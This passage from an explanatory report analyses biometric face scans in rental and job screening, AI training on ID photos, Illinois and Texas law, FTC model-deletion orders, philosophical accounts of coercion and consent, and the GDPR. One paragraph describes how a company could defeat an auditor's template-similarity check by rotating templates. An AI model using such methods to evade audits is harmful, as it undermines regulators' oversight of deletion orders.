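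### The Illinois license and ID card laws

Since 2024, plaintiffs have used Illinois laws on driver's licenses and state ID cards to challenge AI training. They allege that verification vendors trained their models on pictures of these documents, and they seek at least $250 per violation. This theory avoids two of BIPA's limits, because the plaintiffs don't have to show that the vendor measured a face or sold anything.

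IDScan.net, one of the companies Heger sued, reproduces the license law on its website in *Can you scan IDs in Illinois?* Under section 6-117.1 of the state's vehicle code, a business that takes information from a license to identify someone, or during a commercial transaction, may use it only to identify that person or complete the transaction. It may not use the information for "purposes unrelated to the transaction in which it was obtained". If a business misuses someone's information, that person can recover their actual losses or $250 per violation, whichever is higher, plus legal fees.

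The wording seems to favor the plaintiffs, because training a forgery detector on last year's licenses does not identify last year's applicants or complete their leases. If a vendor trained on 100,000 Illinois licenses and a court counted each as a violation, the vendor would owe $25 million.

The law also gives vendors several defenses. It permits any use for which the person "gave express permission". Entrust's consent screen covers improving the service, so Entrust could argue that anyone who clicked "Accept" gave that permission. A vendor that mentioned only an identity check would have a harder time making that argument.

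Another exception lets a business share license information with a third party to detect fraud, provided the recipient uses it only for that purpose. A landlord can therefore send an applicant's license to a vendor for a fraud check. The vendor could also argue that using the license to improve its forgery detector serves the same purpose. The plaintiffs could reply that checking one applicant's license is different from building a product to sell to future clients.

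A third exception covers information that the holder provides in a potential or completed transaction "for the purpose of completing written documents", including applications. Read broadly, it could exempt most rental applications from the law. But it refers to filling in documents, and training a model on a picture of the license is a different purpose.

A court would also have to decide what counts as one violation. A vendor that used the same license to train five models might have violated the law once or five times. The 2024 amendment that limited damages under BIPA doesn't apply to this law.

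### Clearview AI

Clearview's case differs from all of these because the company copied people's photos from public websites, including social media, without asking them. It made templates from the photos so that its customers could search for a face. People did not have to give Clearview a photo to get a home or a job, but they also had no chance to refuse.

People sued Clearview under BIPA and the laws of other states after the *New York Times* reported on it in January 2020. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the two sides agreed to an unusual settlement that would give the class the value of a 23 percent stake if the company went public or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or, by September 30, 2027, demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Illinois residents would each get ten shares of the money, residents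 of California, New York and Virginia five, and other class members one.

A federal appeals court vacated the approval on July 13, 2026. Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, accepted that differences between state laws could justify unequal shares. But every named plaintiff who approved the deal came from a favored state, so when the parties divided the money, nobody represented the people who would get one share. All eight original representatives had refused to agree to the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four others.

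The court did not object to the stake itself or to the lack of an order restricting Clearview's business. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union already barred Clearview from giving private companies access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. Hamilton also called the nationwide claim for unjust enrichment speculative, noting that Clearview had taken only photos that were already public. That reasoning would be weaker against a vendor that trained on a selfie someone had sent privately to rent an apartment.

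The parties can now negotiate again or go to trial. If they reach another deal, the trial judge should consider why the lawyers replaced the original representatives, according to the ruling quoted in Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*.

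## Regulators' cases and orders to delete models

The Illinois suits have mostly ended in payments, which leave trained models in place. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has made several companies agree to destroy models along with the data used to train them. No federal law covers biometric data in general, so the agency relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

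### Deception and unfairness

Freeman and Bowling (2026) explain in *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* that deception is a statement or omission about a material fact that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choice. In a privacy case, the FTC typically compares what a company told people with what it did. An omission can count as deception if it makes the rest of a statement misleading. But a vendor that says it will train AI on selfies and then does so has not broken a promise.

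A practice can be unfair whatever the company said about it, but the FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Freeman and Bowling, who advise companies on privacy law, note that Republican commissioners tend to use this power more sparingly.

The FTC has trouble getting money under either power. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency can't recover consumers' losses or a company's profits under Section 13(b), which it uses to sue in federal court. It also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, only for breaking a later order. According to Freeman and Bowling, the FTC under President Biden responded by signaling that it would rely more on model deletion, which can cost a company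 more than a refund. The current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has urged Congress to restore the agency's power to recover money under Section 13(b), according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026).

### Everalbum

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever, which in February 2017 added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. The company later told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement* (2021). The FTC alleged that this was untrue for most users. Until April 2019, only people in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union, which all had laws on biometric data, could turn the feature off. For everyone else it was on by default.

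Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public sources to create four datasets for developing its face recognition. The company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them.

In the January 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos, the face templates of users who hadn't expressly consented, and any face recognition models developed with users' photos or videos. It paid nothing, but it had to get users' express consent before using their faces to develop face recognition again.

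The FTC accused Everalbum of misdescribing a setting and keeping photos it had promised to delete. It did not accuse the company of breaking a promise never to train on those photos, but its order still required Everalbum to delete every face recognition model built with them. A verification vendor that misstates when it deletes selfies could therefore put its models at risk, even if it never said anything false about training.

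Everalbum stayed in business after losing the models. It also traded as Paravision, whose products did well in the DHS tests of liveness checks and selfie matching.

### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Two contractors helped it build a gallery of tens of thousands of images, according to the FTC. Many were poor-quality pictures from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The software compared customers with this gallery in a one-to-many search and produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched a customer to someone whose alleged offense had taken place thousands of miles away.

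Employees acting on the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police, sometimes in front of the customers' families. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked how often it was wrong afterwards. False matches were more likely at stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mostly white ones.

Customers had no way to avoid the face searches, because Rite Aid didn't tell them about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. The FTC could therefore treat the searches as unfair without finding that the company had broken a promise. It separately accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data security order.

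The December 2023 settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. This last requirement matters for identity checks because the vendor usually has the images and the models, and an order that covered only the landlord's own computers would not reach them.

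### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, wrote to one of OkCupid's founders that the dating site must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, gave it access to nearly three million photos, along with the users' location and demographic information.

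Clarifai paid nothing, did no work for OkCupid in return and signed no agreement limiting its use of the photos, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with service providers, business partners and sister companies, or when the law required it. Before sharing data with anyone else, OkCupid had to tell users and let them opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai belonged to none of these categories and that OkCupid neither told users about the sharing nor let them opt out.

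The FTC began investigating OkCupid after a *New York Times* article in 2019. OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false. In May 2022 the FTC went to court to make OkCupid's parent company, Match, hand over documents, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. On March 30, 2026, the FTC filed a complaint with a single count of deception, together with a settlement.

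The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal data. The order lasts 20 years and requires them to keep records and report to the FTC. It covers OkCupid and any dating service that replaces it, but not Match's other apps, such as Tinder. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they paid nothing. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, this one doesn't require the companies to set up a privacy program. The FTC still listed the case as pending in April 2026 because the order needs a judge's approval.

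### Whether anyone ordered Clarifai to delete its models

On April 7, 2026, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, according to Reuters. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties.

The OkCupid order required neither deletion, since it contains no deletion clause and Clarifai is not a party to it. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. As far as the public record shows, both deletions were voluntary, though they followed years of investigation and the FTC may have asked for the certificate.

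This would matter if a copy of a model turned up. If Everalbum had kept one, it would have violated an FTC order and could have faced fines. If Clarifai had kept one, it might face consequences for making a false statement, but it would not have violated the OkCupid order.

The FTC has obtained more from other companies than from OkCupid. In January 2026 it finalized an order against General Motors over drivers' location and driving data, which requires companies that received the data to delete them. Under a 2024 settlement, the antivirus company Avast had to delete models developed from customers' browsing data, and $16.5 million was available to compensate those customers. Freeman and Bowling report that $15.3 million went to 103,152 people, or about $148 each. These cases show that the limits on the FTC's powers don't fully explain why it obtained less from OkCupid, though OkCupid might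 not have agreed to similar terms in a settlement.

Trahan said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesperson called the criticism "completely baseless".

### What deleting a model involves

To carry out a deletion order, a company has to find every training set that contained the disputed photos and every model trained on those sets. It can't simply remove the photos' effect from a trained model, so even if they made up only 5 percent of a training set, it would normally delete the whole model and train a new one on the remaining 95 percent.

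Models derived from the original are harder to deal with. Suppose a company trained model A on the disputed photos in 2015, fine-tuned it into model B in 2018, and then used B to label pictures for training model C. An order to delete models "developed with" the photos should include B as well as A, because B started from A's settings. C received neither the photos nor those settings, only labels that B produced, so the company could argue that the order doesn't cover it. The wording of Rite Aid's order, which covered "algorithms or other products" developed using the images, would give the FTC a better argument for including C.

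The company also has to find the copies. A model is a file, and engineers may have saved versions from different stages of training, made backups, and installed copies on clients' servers or inside cameras.

### How a regulator could check

A regulator usually depends on what the company tells it. The OkCupid order lets the FTC require sworn reports, inspect documents, question employees and pose as a customer, but it doesn't give the FTC these powers over Clarifai. With such powers over a company, the FTC could compare the company's training logs with its list of deleted files and look for models left off the list.

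It could also test the company's current product, if it had saved some of the old model's output before the deletion. Suppose an auditor had run 100 test photos through the old face matcher and kept the templates. Given the same photos, a product that still used the old model would return nearly identical templates, with a cosine similarity close to 1. A matcher trained independently would encode faces differently, so its templates would usually have a similarity near 0 to the old ones. A value in between could indicate that the company had fine-tuned the old model.

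A company could defeat this test by applying the same rotation to every template. The rotation changes the numbers in each template but not the angles between them, so the matcher works as well as before. The auditor would then have to compare the angles between pairs of test photos. That is weaker evidence, because any two good matchers place photos of the same person close together.

An auditor without the old output would have to look for traces of the images in the new model, and those traces are faint if the model was trained on many people's images.

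### What deletion cannot recover

Clarifai may have used the photos for more than 11 years. It didn't tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. It has had contracts with the US military and has received investment from Nvidia. If the models helped it win business, it keeps the money and the customers. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that the models could also survive through licensing or in derived models. Clarifai said it hadn't shared the data, but a company can license a model without handing over the photos.

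Deleting a model can't undo decisions that clients made with it. A renter whom a landlord rejected because of a face-matching error still doesn't get the home. Clients may also have stored templates that only the deleted model can compare with new faces. To keep using face logins, they would have to compute new templates from stored selfies or scan everyone again, which gives them a reason to keep the selfies.

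The threat of deletion may still deter companies. A vendor that has spent years developing a face matcher can lose more by destroying it than by paying a small settlement. The threat is weaker if the company has replaced the model before the order comes.

### The Texas settlements

Texas has regulated biometric data since 2009. Like Illinois, it requires companies to get people's consent before collecting the data, but in Texas only the attorney general can sue. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, whereas the FTC cannot seek penalties in a first case under Section 5.

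In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. The state had accused it of making face templates from photos on Facebook without consent, to suggest whom users should tag. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion to settle three sets of claims, about face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing, so the amount for the biometric claims can't be determined from the total. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, and the money went to the state, not to the people whose faces or voices were at issue.

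Facebook had already shut down the tagging system in 2021 and announced that it would delete the templates of more than a billion people, but it kept DeepFace, the model that made them. An order that covered only "biometric data" could likewise let a company delete its templates and keep the model.

The Texas law now offers little protection against the use of biometric data to train AI. An amendment in force since January 2026 exempts using the data to develop AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A face matcher identifies individuals, so its maker can't easily rely on this exemption. But the amendment also exempts AI developed to prevent fraud or identity theft, which is how verification vendors describe their products.

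### Renters, job applicants and workers

None of these cases concerned a scan required to get a home or a job. The FTC's action against TransUnion over tenant screening concerned eviction records, not faces. In 2019 the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to investigate HireVue's facial analysis of job applicants. The FTC never announced a case against HireVue, which has dropped the analysis since then.

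European regulators have acted on behalf of people already at work. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority fined a company €725,000 for scanning employees' fingerprints to record their attendance. Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million in November 2024 for several violations and barred it from further use of face recognition to verify its couriers. The UK regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning staff to record their attendance. The practices in these cases are closer to Uber drivers' selfies and Illinois time clocks than those in any FTC case, but the cases concerned the scans themselves, not AI training.

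### Whether disclosure is a complete defense

Critics of the FTC's reliance on deception argue that a vendor can escape enforcement by disclosing AI training in its terms. The agency's own description of the OkCupid case gives them some support, as its consumer protection director said that it "enforces the privacy promises that companies make". ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* advises companies to make sure their privacy notices cover any sharing with AI companies and to avoid phrases such as "we never". A company can follow that advice and keep sharing the data. Entrust, whose consent screen covers product improvement, would be much harder to accuse of deception than OkCupid.

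But disclosure in the fine print may not be enough. The *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information* (May 2023) warns companies against half-truths, such as naming some uses of biometric data while leaving out other material ones. It cites a case against Twitter, which asked users for phone numbers to secure their accounts and also used the numbers for advertising. A vendor does something similar if it asks for a selfie "to verify your identity" and mentions training only deep in its policy. The FTC would have to persuade a court that reasonable renters wouldn't notice the disclosure and that knowing about the training would have affected their choice. The second point is harder to prove for a renter who would have accepted any terms to see the home.

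An unfairness claim doesn't have that problem, because the test is whether people could reasonably avoid the harm. According to the policy statement, they can't if "access to essential goods and services is conditioned on providing the information". This describes a compulsory scan for a lease fairly well, even if the landlord disclosed everything. A landlord could answer that a self-guided tour is not essential when an agent can show the home instead. Unlike the Illinois act, the statement also includes ordinary photographs in its definition of biometric information, so a vendor that kept only selfies would still be covered.

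The FTC would find it harder to prove substantial injury. Rite Aid's customers faced searches and public accusations, but a renter may notice no effect when a vendor trains on their selfie. The FTC could argue that thieves could steal the images a vendor keeps for training, but Ferguson might not accept this. In two 2024 cases against location data companies, he agreed that selling people's precise location without meaningful consent was unfair, but rejected the claim that keeping data indefinitely was unfair in itself. He might also regard a click on "Accept" as consent.

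The vendor would then argue that training also benefits renters by reducing fraud and errors. But Entrust already lets its clients opt out of training, which makes it harder to justify denying renters the same choice.

### The current status of the 2023 policy statement

The policy statement doesn't bind the FTC or create rights for anyone, so the agency would still have to prove a violation of the law itself. The three commissioners who issued it, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, have left. The FTC has not announced that it is withdrawing the statement, though in September 2026 it rescinded a 2021 statement on health apps as "obsolete", according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026).

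The biometric statement's warning that biased face recognition could lead to unlawful discrimination no longer reflects the FTC's position. In August 2026, the agency announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it would bring no discrimination claims under Section 5. It also agreed to modify orders against two car dealers and a person previously associated with a third. The Rite Aid order is not among those listed in Compliance Alliance's *FTC Ditches ‘Disparate Impact’* (2026). The FTC could still object to a company's failure to test its software, but probably not on the ground that the errors fall mostly on Black renters.

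The FTC can still use the rest of the unfairness argument. On August 19, 2026, it proposed a policy against deceptive and unfair pricing based on people's personal data, according to Willkie's *FTC seeks public comment on its proposed policy on personalized pricing* (2026). The current commissioners are therefore willing to apply the argument to the use of personal data, but they have not yet applied it to a compulsory face scan.

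## Whether consent is free when refusal costs a home or a job

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. In the philosopher Heidi Hurd's example, it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". When a renter clicks "Accept" before a face scan, the landlord and the verification vendor treat the click as such permission. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, argues that consent to the use of personal data is meaningful only if people have the relevant information, can weigh the risks and benefits, and decide without coercion or undue manipulation. A renter's consent to a scan usually falls short on the first two conditions. Whether it is voluntary depends on what makes a choice free, which philosophers dispute.

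### What renters know and understand

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says that before people consent, they need to know who is responsible for the data, what type of data it is, what it is for, that they can withdraw consent, and whether software will make decisions about them. Renters often don't know which companies are involved. In a survey of 1,100 California tenants for TechEquity's *Screened Out* (2025), only 3 percent could identify the company that had assessed their application. The survey question was about tenant-screening companies, but a verification vendor is just as easy to overlook.

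Shedlock, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia, describes looking for an apartment in Atlanta. Several rental companies sent him from their application to another company's phone app, which showed him an agreement before it used the camera. The agreement typically contained a vague promise not to use his data improperly. He clicked yes without knowing what the companies would do with the scans.

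Even a renter who read every term would struggle to judge the risk, because that would require knowing how well the vendor encrypts its files, trains its staff and vets its suppliers. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and still describes his own decisions about it as based on "a wild guess". A renter who accepts can also see the apartment that afternoon, while any harm is uncertain and may be years away.

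### Whether people read the terms or refuse

Hardly anyone reads terms of this kind. Solove cites a study in which Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. At that rate, if a landlord had 5,000 applicants, five to ten of them would open the terms. Separately, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that making people click "I agree" next to the terms raised readership by only 1 percent.

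Simplifying privacy notices may not help much. When Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton showed people notices of varying simplicity, the simpler versions had essentially no effect on how well people understood the notice, how much they were willing to disclose, or what rights they expected to have. In a 2014 Pew survey, 52 percent of respondents wrongly thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects about users confidential. A link to a policy may therefore reassure some people who would object to the policy if they read it.

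These studies were about software and websites. Renters might read more carefully when a company asks to scan their face, although they are often in more of a hurry than people buying software.

Surveys by the rental industry suggest that many renters accept new technology. In one by Rently, 46 percent of respondents wanted secure entry with ID verification and one-time codes, according to Multifamily Executive's *Renters Embrace AI—But Want Transparency*. But 47 percent wanted to be able to opt out of AI features, and 74 percent were less comfortable if a company used AI without disclosing it. RENX, a Canadian real estate news site, reports on a 2025 study in which roughly 60 to 75 percent of renters were comfortable with or neutral about AI tools in their buildings, depending on the tool. The tools included predictive maintenance, and renters who accept that may still object to face scans.

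Neither survey measured how many people refuse when a landlord asks. Shedlock objected to the scans but clicked yes. Enzer (2022), a Texas renter, did the same, as he describes in *In Texas, facial recognition is becoming a way of life*. The leasing office texted him to ask for a face scan after he and his wife had spent hundreds of dollars on the application and deposit. He thought an agent could have looked at his license instead, but he didn't want to start the search again. Both men wrote about their searches because they disliked the scans, so they aren't typical renters. But their accounts show why high compliance would be poor evidence of agreement. Better evidence would come from offering renters two equally quick ways to tour a home, with a scan or by showing an ID to a person, and counting how many chose each.

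### Threats and offers

The most influential modern account of coercion comes from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies it to six conditions, and requiring a biometric scan to tour a rental seems to meet all of them. The landlord wants to keep the renter from touring without a scan and tells her that she won't get a door code if she refuses. She believes this, and it makes refusing less attractive. She doesn't refuse, partly to avoid being left without a code.

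Ordinary sales fit this description too, since a baker also withholds bread from people who don't pay. Most philosophers therefore add that coercion requires a threat, not just an offer. Unlike an offer, a threat leaves the person worse off than some baseline if she refuses. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen.

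Nozick's slave example separates these two meanings. A slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because the slave would otherwise be beaten, but it is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. When the two baselines lead to different answers, Nozick uses the one preferred by the person receiving the proposal, so he counts this one as a threat.

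For a renter who finds that 12 of 16 homes require a scan, whether the demand is an offer or a threat depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is common practice, the demand is an offer, because scans are now usual and a landlord who turns her away for refusing leaves her no worse off than she could have expected. A few years earlier, when an agent would normally have opened the door, the same demand would have been a threat. By this measure, each demand becomes *less* coercive as more landlords adopt scans and renters have fewer ways to avoid them, which counts against using common practice as the baseline.

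The moral baseline avoids that problem but requires deciding whether landlords owe people a tour without a scan. Nozick's later work suggests that they don't. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a worker who must work or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone who limited the worker's options acted within their rights. By this reasoning, the renter chooses freely as long as each of the 12 landlords had a right to require the scan, and the same would be true if all 16 required it and had that right.

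Zimmerman (1981) argues in *Coercive Wage Offers* that an offer can be coercive. An employer on an island might offer a destitute person work for very low pay while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman regards this offer as coercive because the employer is blocking a better alternative. A landlord who merely requires a scan isn't blocking one, but a group of landlords who agreed to end agent-led tours so that renters had to accept scans would come much closer to doing so.

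### What a landlord owes a renter

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) developed the moral baseline into a two-part test. A proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the person worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The first condition usually means that the other side threatens to violate the person's rights.

When a landlord requires a biometric scan for a first tour, the renter's main difficulty is showing that turning her away would violate her rights. Landlords can generally decide how to show their property, so she usually has no right to a tour without the scan. But Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Can my landlord require me to use facial recognition* says that compulsory biometric entry could violate disability or anti-discrimination laws. If a disability prevents her from using the scan, she may have a right to an alternative, and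 refusing her one would then leave her worse off than she ought to be.

Enzer's case is closer to coercion. If the landlord did not mention the scan until after taking his money, and would have kept the money if he refused, Enzer could argue that the landlord changed the terms after he had paid and threatened to keep money he had a right to get back. A worker can have an even stronger claim when an employer withholds wages for completed shifts until the worker scans a finger, because the employer is threatening to keep money it already owes.

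Wertheimer's test can't help decide the hardest question, whether landlords have a right to require compulsory scans, because it applies only after that question is answered. People who call these scans coercive usually mean that landlords should have no such right. Kiener, in *Coercion*, lists circularity among the objections to moral accounts like Wertheimer's, but also notes that those who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they can't directly explain when it makes consent invalid.

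### Whether four homes are enough

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described autonomous people as partly shaping their own lives. This takes appropriate mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options, according to *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000). Raz described two people who lack adequate options. A man trapped in a pit can decide only trivial things, such as when to eat. A woman alone on an island with a wild animal that hunts her can think only about survival.

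A renter with four homes left is in neither position, and Raz didn't think that people need any particular option to be autonomous. Whether four homes are enough depends on what they are like. If she can afford one near her work, she can refuse the scan without losing much. If she can't afford any of them, she has no real alternative. Shedlock eventually leased an apartment in a complex where he wasn't asked for a scan, so he did have an adequate alternative, though he couldn't have known that when he first clicked yes.

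The number of homes open to a renter who refuses a scan also matters, because applicants don't get every home they want. Suppose a renter has an independent 10 percent chance of getting each home. With all 16 available, her chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. With only the four that don't require a scan, it falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. She could still find a home if she refused, but her chance of getting one from this list would fall by more than half.

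Raz's standard is vague about when a person's options become adequate. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues for judging whether a set of options is the best for a person, not just whether it is adequate. He finds no plausible case for guaranteeing everyone an adequate set or the best one. So even if four homes are too few, it doesn't follow that landlords have to provide more.

Other accounts focus on power or pressure. Joan McGregor argues that a stronger party can coerce through bargaining power alone if the weaker party depends on it, and it can influence whether they suffer some serious harm and takes advantage of this. A landlord with the only vacancy in town could meet that description, but one of 16 landlords probably doesn't. Joel Feinberg measured coercion by how much pressure the person feels. By that measure, the same screen may coerce a renter who has to move out tomorrow but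 not someone who is casually browsing.

Nozick and Wertheimer ask whether somebody has acted wrongly, while Raz and Feinberg look more at the chooser's situation. People treat consent as a sign of what someone wants, but a renter may click "Accept" only because she has nowhere else to go, even when the landlord acts entirely within the law. Her options are therefore the better guide to how much the click reveals about what she wants. Whether the landlord did anything wrong matters much more in deciding whether to punish the landlord.

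### The case for allowing the condition

If having few options made consent invalid, many agreements that almost everyone accepts would be invalid. Landlords already require deposits, references and proof of income, which many renters would rather not provide. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* defends the view that even a patient who accepts unwelcome conditions in a medical trial because no treatment exists for the disease can be choosing voluntarily. A rule that invalidated every agreement made out of need would also hurt poor people, since nobody could safely sign a lease with them.

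Fraud hurts renters as well as landlords. A false listing can cost someone a deposit, and a thief who signs a lease in another person's name can leave that person with the debt.

A ban would also take away something some renters want. Half the respondents in Rently's survey valued being able to tour homes after hours, when an agent might not be available. Solove criticizes consent but still argues that autonomy requires some freedom to choose "even when people's choices are not in their best interest".

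These are good reasons to let landlords offer scans and check identity, but they don't establish that a scan should be the only way in. To justify that, a landlord would have to show that the alternatives let in many more impostors or cost much more. The argument from medical trials has the same limit, because it defends only conditions that serve a purpose, such as producing something of value to society.

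### Whether anyone can consent to face surveillance

Some critics think better choices would not solve the problem. In 2019 Facebook started asking users to opt in to face recognition. Hartzog and Selinger (2019), in *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition*, gave the company some credit for not forcing the technology on people but said its efforts reflected "superficial views of autonomy and consent". Users could refuse and keep their accounts, so the objection did not depend on refusal having serious consequences.

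Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that valid consent to face surveillance is impossible. The risks are too obscure for individuals to assess, and even if they could, one person's permission doesn't protect everyone else's interest in going about unrecognized. For example, a tenant can agree to have her face in her apartment building's database, but the camera at the entrance also films her visitors and the neighbors who objected.

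A one-to-one check before a tour doesn't track the renter, so it isn't surveillance in this sense. Selinger and Hartzog make a weaker claim about such checks, that there is "good reason to be skeptical" of consent as a justification for *any* use of face recognition. The argument about obscure risks applies to a rental check if the vendor keeps the images. The argument about other people is harder to apply unless the vendor also searches the faces of earlier applicants.

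Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even seemingly harmless uses get people accustomed to the technology, which makes mass surveillance more likely, and that a ban is therefore the only adequate response. If this is right, every renter who accepts a scan makes it slightly harder for the next one to refuse. But people may distinguish between uses better than Hartzog predicts. Shedlock, for example, unlocks his phone with his face but was still alarmed when rental companies asked for a scan.

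### Consent with limited legal force

Solove agrees that most consent in privacy law is fictional but doesn't want to abolish consent. The law treats consent as either present or absent, and gives companies broad permission when it is present. Solove proposes an intermediate category called murky consent, which would give companies only a weak and restricted license that regulators could declare invalid.

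A company relying on murky consent would have to ask for consent appropriately, avoid defeating people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and not expose them to unreasonable risk. A renter who accepts a scan expects the company to check that she matches her license. Under these duties, her click could authorize that comparison without authorizing three years of storage or a release of all her legal claims, even if the terms mentioned both.

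This proposal suits rental scans well because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular renter was coerced. Renters would get the same protection however many good alternatives they had. The main disadvantage is that companies would not know in advance which uses a regulator might find disloyal or unreasonably risky, and renters would depend on the regulator's willingness to act.

### Consent to the check and consent to training

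Someone who thinks landlords may require a scan can still object to a requirement to let the vendor train AI on it. The check helps the landlord decide whether to hand over a door code, while training happens later and helps the vendor check other clients' applicants. The landlord can rent out the apartment without the training, as Entrust's clients do when they opt out of it.

Kiener describes a view of coercion on which a proposal can be illegitimate because it ties an otherwise legitimate act to an unrelated demand, as blackmail does. A landlord may refuse to show someone a home, and a vendor may ask people to contribute to its training data, but making the home depend on the contribution uses the renter's need for housing to get something that has little to do with housing. Even if this isn't coercion, it may be exploitation, in which the stronger side uses its position to take an unfair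 share of the benefits.

A vendor could reply that training on applicants' images is related to screening them, since a better forgery detector protects both landlords and honest renters. If applicants could refuse, those who agreed might differ from those who didn't, and the model could then work worse for groups that mostly refused. These are real drawbacks to allowing refusal, but the benefit of training goes mainly to future applicants, while the current applicant bears the risk that thieves will steal the stored images. Vendors can also get images in other ways, such as by paying volunteers.

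Asking about training separately would remove most of the pressure to agree. Renters could leave a second checkbox for training empty and still get the door code, which Entrust's single "Accept" button doesn't allow. A checkbox wouldn't ensure that renters understand the choice, though. Few people know that a trained model can remain after their photo is deleted, so they may agree because they wrongly believe they can undo the decision later.

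A landlord might instead offer a discount to renters who agree to let their data be used to train AI. California's privacy law lets businesses charge different prices if the difference reasonably reflects the value of the consumer's data, according to Solove. One selfie and one license are probably worth little. Most people would be free to refuse a $5 discount on an application fee, but a poor renter could find it very hard to turn down $200 off the monthly rent.

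### The European test of free consent

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether consent is free depends partly on what happens to a person who refuses. Article 4 defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under recital 42, one of the introductory notes that explain the regulation, consent isn't free if the person has no genuine choice or can't refuse "without detriment". The UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU.

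Under Article 7 of the GDPR, regulators and courts deciding whether consent is free must pay particular attention to whether a company made a contract conditional on consent to data uses that the contract doesn't require. The European Data Protection Board presumes that such consent is not free. Recital 43 adds that consent should not count where there is "a clear imbalance" between the person and the organization, such as when the organization is a public authority. It also presumes that consent isn't free if people can't agree to different uses separately.

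Suppose a letting agency in Dublin requires a face scan before a viewing and relies on the applicant's consent. Losing the viewing is a detriment, so the agency would have to argue that the scan is necessary. That would be difficult if its staff already inspect passports by hand for other properties. If the agency offered both methods with the same wait and price, people who chose the scan would probably have consented freely. If the same consent button also covered AI training, the consent would more clearly not be free, because a viewing doesn't require AI training and the applicant couldn't refuse it separately.

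A company can sometimes avoid this test by not asking for consent, because the GDPR permits some uses of personal data on other grounds, including a company's "legitimate interests". The UK regulator told Onfido that it could probably train its models on that basis. The GDPR may therefore allow training without any request for consent, even though it is strict about bundled requests for consent to the same training. For the identity check itself, the company also needs explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions, because face data used to identify someone has special protection.

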